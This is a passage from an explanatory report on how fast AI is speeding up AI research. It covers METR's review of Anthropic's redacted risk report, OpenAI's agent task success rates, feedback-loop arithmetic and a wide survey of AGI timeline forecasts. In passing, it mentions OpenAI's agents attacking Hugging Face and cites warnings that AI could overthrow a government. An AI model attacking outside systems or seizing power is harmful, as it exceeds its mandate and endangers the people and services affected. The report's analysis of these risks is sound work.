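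Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

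His reason is plausible, but companies also have an interest in what the public learns about their pace. Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2.

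The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses signs of acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, so METR reached no conclusion on this.

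### OpenAI's figures of 18 November

OpenAI published its own measurements two weeks after METR's. It estimates that its agents now complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

If we fit METR's curve to those two pairs of numbers and treat the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon for everyday research at OpenAI is roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon would have doubled about every five months, which is close to the recent trend in METR's tests. But even the October figure is much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. Everyday research tasks are probably messier than test tasks, and agents often lack background that an employee would have.

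OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they have learned what agents are good at, the success rate would rise even without a better model. They may also be giving agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. The rates vary a lot by type of task:

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
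| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training or testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was at least 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This suggests OpenAI is some way short of having an Automated Coder, which would require it to be willing to lose all its software engineers to keep its agents. But the staff didn't actually have to give anything up, and their answers deserve the same caution as Anthropic's polls.

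OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's trend since late 2024. That is about 1.17 times as fast, well below METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of baseline. Epoch AI's trend begins when reasoning models had already raised the pace, while METR compares Anthropic's past year with a period that includes slower months in 2024. OpenAI may also have accelerated less than Anthropic. Either way, Anthropic's figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

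People still supply most of the central ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited only people.

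### What makes a feedback loop grow or fade

Suppose that a better model doubles the amount of research a company can do, and that researchers then use the extra capacity to build the next model. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder the next improvement is. If the next improvement takes $d$ times as much work and research capacity has grown by a factor of $c$, then

$$\text{next waiting time}=\text{last waiting time}\times\frac{d}{c}$$

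The table starts with an improvement that takes 12 months and assumes that each one doubles research capacity, so $c=2$.

| Improvement | Each takes 1.5 times the work of the last | Each takes 3 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |

In the middle column the loop grows, and the waiting times get shorter until another constraint stops them from shrinking further. The loop fades in the last column, even though AI helps just as much at every step.

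A bottleneck can turn the first case into the second. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and twice as many researchers sharing the same chips do less than twice as much research. If capacity rose only 1.4-fold with each improvement, and each improvement took 1.5 times as much work as the last, the gaps between improvements would grow slightly, from about 12 months to 13 and then 14. Companies keep buying chips, so progress could still continue at a good pace, but the loop would not be driving it.

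METR's estimate of about 2x does not show whether AI sped up research once or started a loop in which the pace keeps rising. AI could have doubled the pace when it became good at programming, with no further increase after that. In a growing loop, the pace would rise to three times the old rate, then four, and so on. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

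### The case for expecting it to fade

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Computer chips are a standard example. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This is strong evidence that research gets harder, but it counts less against the feedback loop than it seems to. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so the number of researchers needed rose by only about 15% with each doubling ($18^{1/21}\approx1.15$). If AI research became harder at that rate and each improvement doubled research capacity, the loop would grow quickly. Thorstad could reply that easy ideas may run out much faster in AI research than they did in chipmaking, or that better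 AI won't double research capacity each time. No public data is good enough to settle either point, and Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst doubts that AI caused the acceleration, because the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. He suspects that companies are expanding newer methods from a very low base, which brings fast gains until it becomes too expensive to continue. The timing supports him for 2024 and 2025, and METR agrees that other causes mattered in late 2025. But METR had figures for Anthropic's training computing in many separate areas and ruled out faster growth in computing as the explanation. That answers part of his argument, though other companies may differ from Anthropic.

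The technology writer Ramez Naam made a simpler objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He saw no improvement in how well OpenAI's models did on real research tasks. OpenAI's November figures do show improvement, with success on the longer tasks nearly tripling since March. But these are the company's own estimates, and OpenAI had warned in September that its overall progress was probably slower than its measures of research activity suggested.

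People who think the feedback loop is growing can cite how fast AI's role has expanded. In August, Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role and found that it led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although people still supervised the work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

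The data are consistent with even earlier dates. If the share of work that Claude leads follows an S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August, it would reach about 92% by February 2027. Two points are far too few to trust such a curve, and the last few percent could take longest if they consist of choosing what to study. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at this, but one who works on pretraining was not at all confident that this would last.

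## Surveys, forecasting models and individual experts on when AGI will arrive

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled shifted some forecasts by years within a week. Other forecasts still quoted at the end of 2026 are based on answers given months or even two years earlier, so they don't reflect it. The central dates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2050.

### Panels and volunteer forecasters

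The Forecasting Research Institute collected the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median superforecaster gave 2047. Both forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups considered about 80% likely.

Experts on the same panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have changed history as much as agriculture or the rise of humans did. Their forecasts imply only a $0.80\times0.25=20\%$ chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first is an average and the second is a product of medians. Still, some panelists apparently think AI could remake society without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI.

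AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AGI was 2042, but they answered in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Metaculus volunteers can change their forecasts at any time. On 26 October 2026, ten days before METR published its report on Anthropic, their median forecast was 3 September 2027 for "weakly general AI" and 8 November 2030 for the harder "general AI system". Since July, the first median had moved about one year earlier, from August 2028, and the second about two years earlier, from October 2032.

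Over a longer period, the medians have changed little. On Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of December 2026 in December 2024, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. By October 2026, both medians had moved several months later, despite the progress in between. The volunteers had moved their dates later and then most of the way back.

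Two oddities in the October figures show that such medians are only loosely consistent. A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, a date already past, presumably because some forecasters think a qualifying system already exists but the question has not yet been resolved. A smaller group of 357 forecasters expects superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be January 2030, ten months before the first "general AI system". Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and different people answered the two questions. Still, superintelligence could arrive before general AI only if it could not yet assemble the model car in Metaculus' robotics test.

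### Forecasts from individuals

Shane Legg has kept nearly the same date for fifteen years. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that human-level AI would most likely arrive around 2025, barring something like a nuclear war, and that the average of his forecast was 2028. He based the forecast on the growth of computing power and data, much as Moravec did. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023, he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He has since applied the date to "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental work an ordinary person typically can, a far lower standard than LEAP's.

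Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, because agents could not keep learning on the job and had several other gaps. That December, after trying some new coding agents, he wrote in a post that his profession was being "dramatically refactored" (quoted by Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*). This remark does not amount to a new date, because a programmer can be astonished by coding agents and still think that the other gaps will take years to close.

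Paul Christiano has become much more alarmed. In 2023 he estimated a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months there would be "a disaster that kills very large numbers of people" or that someone, or something, would overthrow the government. He was on OpenAI's board by then but was speaking for himself. His warning is about harm and gives no date for AGI, and "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 30%.

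Ajeya Cotra, whose median forecast in 2022 was 2040, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively", she meant that she was describing where an extrapolation leads. She also asked for much more concrete and much better evidence than the public now has. Cotra and Christiano are married, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two strangers. Mother Jones adds that even in their circle, most people expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

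Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He also called AI's abilities "spiky", far above human level in mathematics but below it in some aspects of common sense.

Scott Alexander is one of the few individuals to publish a whole distribution, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main reason for early dates is the trend in time horizons, which recursive self-improvement might steepen. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, models that never learn to remember properly, and the possibility that he is wrong about everything.

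Alexander separately forecasts what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI being able to do those jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Adding ten years to his median date for AI with that ability gives 2044, so someone who measures AGI by its effect on office work could share all his technical views and still give a much later date.

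### The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November

The AI Futures Project had last revised its forecasts on 16 August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted to rely less on METR's time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers.

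An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters subtract one and ask how long the remainder takes to double. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes engineers twice as fast today, an Automated Coder would make them 17 times as fast, and the remainder doubles every six months. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings, or two years.

The authors felt "somewhat more confident" after this work. Less than three months later they replaced the forecast. Lifland and colleagues began with METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace and of AI's share in the acceleration. A simple calculation from METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% comes close to their result:

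$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx1.7$$

On this reading, AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which is a much bigger change than employees working 1.7 times as fast. The group calculates that this acceleration is five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario.

The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. The same formula converts METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 into a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If AI's share is also 80% at OpenAI, the formula converts OpenAI's pace of about 1.17 into only 1.14.

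In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. A result that unlikely should raise doubts about the measurement as well as the model. Suppose that METR would report such a figure 70% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not (both numbers are invented). Someone who fully trusted the August model would then conclude

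$$\frac{0.04\times0.7}{0.04\times0.7+0.96\times0.1}\approx0.23$$

and still think the acceleration was probably smaller. The group instead concluded that its model had been wrong. This is defensible, since the model was a rough one and the METR report was not the only evidence, but Lifland and colleagues could not settle on what the fault was. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

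They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways:

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of improvement, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
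| Uplift per point of the capabilities index | The growing benefit from each extra point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A runaway loop in software alone, if one occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| The August model, filtered | Only those simulated futures with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. With uplift per index point, the date is December if we take staff reports at face value, and July if we assume that AI did nothing useful a year ago.

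Six methods nearly all point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because they share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's report, and others on Anthropic's records or on the kind of staff estimate that METR considers very weak. If METR had misjudged Anthropic's pace, most of the dates would shift together.

The filtered model needs particularly careful interpretation. The group runs it many times with different settings and keeps only the runs that match the acceleration METR found. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs would pass this filter, and those have the most extreme settings. The date is so early because, in the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When the group also required the AI-driven acceleration to have been only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

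After weighing all this, every member of the group expected SAR to arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though the same post calls for an industry-wide pause.

### A forecast that had already moved twice

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, although the forecasters who wrote it had later median estimates. In December 2025, the group released a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. Kokotajlo then gave "around 2030" as his own date, and the model put superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported.

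By spring 2026, forecast dates were getting earlier again. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. By August, he gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

Much of this comes from one assumption about how much AI will help before it can automate coding completely. The December 2025 model gave later dates largely because the group had come to expect less of that help. METR's report suggests that AI is already helping a lot, which contradicts that lower expectation. The group is right to revise its forecasts when it learns something, and it publishes its revisions openly, but three large changes in a year and a half suggest that its next forecast could also differ from this one by years.

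### Mowshowitz's reasons for staying under 50%

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be short. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, but "not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even if nobody slowed down.

He argues that measurements of past progress are noisy and that a small error in the growth rate produces a large error in the predicted date. An ability that has to grow a hundredfold would take 13 months if it doubled every two months and 20 months if it doubled every three. Nobody knows exactly what a SAR would require, and governments or companies might intervene.

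Mowshowitz also thinks many people overreacted to METR's report because they had ignored earlier evidence. He points out that six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. For someone who believed that estimate, METR's figure was a modest revision. He made only small changes to his own forecast, and asks whether anyone's view of the future should depend so much on a few points on one company's graph.

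This disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 45% chance would call it "unlikely" and one who gives it 55% would call it "likely", but they should make almost the same preparations.

### Why the dates differ

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR, with no large deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
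| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Legg | 2023, repeated since | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI system | November 2030 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AGI | 2042 |
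| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

Differences in definition explain only part of this spread. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Such a system would probably meet LEAP's definition once somebody sold it cheaply enough, so their forecast would greatly surprise LEAP's median expert.

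Some of the remaining gap is due to when the panelists answered. LEAP's panelists replied before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and six months before METR's report. They might give earlier dates today. Experts were already moving slowly in that direction. Those who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 raised their average rating of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

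Forecasts also depend on who makes them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that each has a weakness and none is especially reliable. People inside AI companies see unreleased models but have reasons to believe in their product. Academics have less at stake but may know last year's systems better than current ones. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is a silly idea rarely choose questions about it.

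These groups can overlook each other's forecasts. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the dates under discussion now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect current methods to fail. The median expert forecast in LEAP falls outside that range.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises a different LEAP question, in which panelists chose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The slowest scenario already described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less had to pick it. The question about AGI's date does not use those scenarios, but the criticism is a reason to read the exact wording before quoting any of the panel's results.

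### Davidson's base-rate method

Forecasters disagree most deeply over whether to extend recent trends or to ask how often this kind of prediction comes true. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to answer that question without using evidence about how capable AI had become.

He treated each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, as an attempt to build AGI that failed. If the first attempt had a chance $f$ of success and $n$ attempts have failed, the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ is

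$$P=\frac{m}{\frac{1}{f}+n-1+m}$$

The chance for any single year falls as the failures accumulate, because each one is a little more evidence that the problem is hard.

The best-known rule of this kind, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, sets $f$ at one half. That would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of AGI in their first year, which Davidson found absurd. He looked instead at other ambitious research, including how long mathematicians take to settle notable conjectures, and chose values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

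With $f$ at 1 in 300, 64 failures up to 2020 and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 was $16/379$, or about 4%. The two ends of his range give 1.5% and 9%. Davidson also counted attempts by researchers' effort or computing power instead of years. Both had grown quickly, so the coming years contained many more attempts than the past ones. His overall estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%.

With the same $f$ of 1 in 300 and six more failures, the simple version gives AGI only about a 0.5% chance of arriving in 2027 or 2028. This base rate is a good estimate for someone who knows nothing about AI except that attempts to build AGI have not yet succeeded. It leaves out better information that forecasters should use, such as the fact that AI now proves famous theorems.

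Davidson later moved on from this method and extended Cotra's computing model. The toy model that Lifland and colleagues used in November gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of results, including his own:

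| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
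| AI solves a problem like those with a Millennium Prize | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd's guesses for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. The last forecast comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. Todd was thinking of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had not yet confirmed it when he wrote in October, but the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later. He had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

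Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that tended to be too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promise something within six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought was wild, did well by comparison, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

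He blames two mistakes for his misses. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equal progress, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concludes, from recent benchmark results, that the median expert on the institute's panel is substantially underestimating progress. In the spring survey, the institute asked for forecasts of the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of 2026. All three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

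The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months. But the same group didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which would mean taking over three years for little more than one doubling. This is probably because people who give a cautious date for a distant milestone seldom check it against what they expect next year, though the panelists may have foreseen an abrupt slowdown.

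### What the scores leave out

A forecaster's poor record of predicting benchmark results does not necessarily mean that their date for AGI is too late. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart or *AI 2027* suggest. The gap is also widening, because the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict. Naam uses little evidence from Anthropic, which has released less detail but is where METR found the largest acceleration.

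Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most people, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. LEAP's definition of AGI falls between benchmark questions and economic ones. It describes abilities, as a benchmark does, but applies them to real jobs. The experts' errors about mathematics therefore justify moving their 2050 date earlier, but they don't show by how much.

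The errors in Todd's table are not independent either. If progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters did not expect it to continue, that one mistake could explain most of the misses. Eighteen months is also a short record compared with the history of such forecasts. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

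### Combining a trend, a survey and an evolution-based estimate

A forecaster who trusts none of these sources completely can give each a weight. Every probability in this example is invented. Suppose that a trend model gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a survey gives 5%. If the trend model gets weight $w$, the combined chance is

$$P=0.60\,w+0.05\,(1-w)$$

Equal weights give a combined chance of 32.5%, but averaging is valid only if both sources mean the same thing by AGI. A mismatch in definitions can distort the result as much as a badly chosen weight. For example, if the trend model's 60% were for SAR, and there were only an even chance that a system meeting LEAP's definition would also exist by then, the model's figure would fall to 30% and the combined chance to 17.5%.

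The six extrapolations from November should also not get the weight of six separate forecasts. They share so much evidence that this would count METR's report several times.

Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives more influence to a source that is nearly certain. The odds here are 1.5 for the trend model and about 0.053 for the survey. Their geometric mean is 0.28, which is a probability of 22%.

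Averaging median dates is worse than averaging probabilities. Suppose the trend model's median is 2027 and the survey's is 2057, so the midpoint is 2042. If the trend model gives a 95% chance of AGI by 2032 and the survey gives 8%, the equally weighted average is already above 50% by 2032, ten years before that midpoint. The combined forecast crosses 50% early because the trend model puts almost all its probability on dates up to 2032, but it keeps a long tail of late dates from the survey.

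The last column of the table adds an estimate based on Cotra's evolution anchor. Since nobody can afford $10^{41}$ FLOP any time soon, someone using that anchor might allow only a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. This estimate has a weight of 10%, the same weight Cotra gave the anchor, and the trend model and the survey share the other 90% in their original proportions.

| Weight on the trend model | Trend and survey only | With the evolution-based estimate |
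|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0% | 14.6% |
| 40% | 27.0% | 24.5% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 60% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 80% | 49.0% | 44.3% |

Including the new estimate lowers the result by one to five percentage points, mostly because it takes weight away from the trend model. The estimate's own value matters little, since raising it from 0% to 10% would add only one point to any row. Raising the trend model's weight from 40% to 60% adds about ten points.
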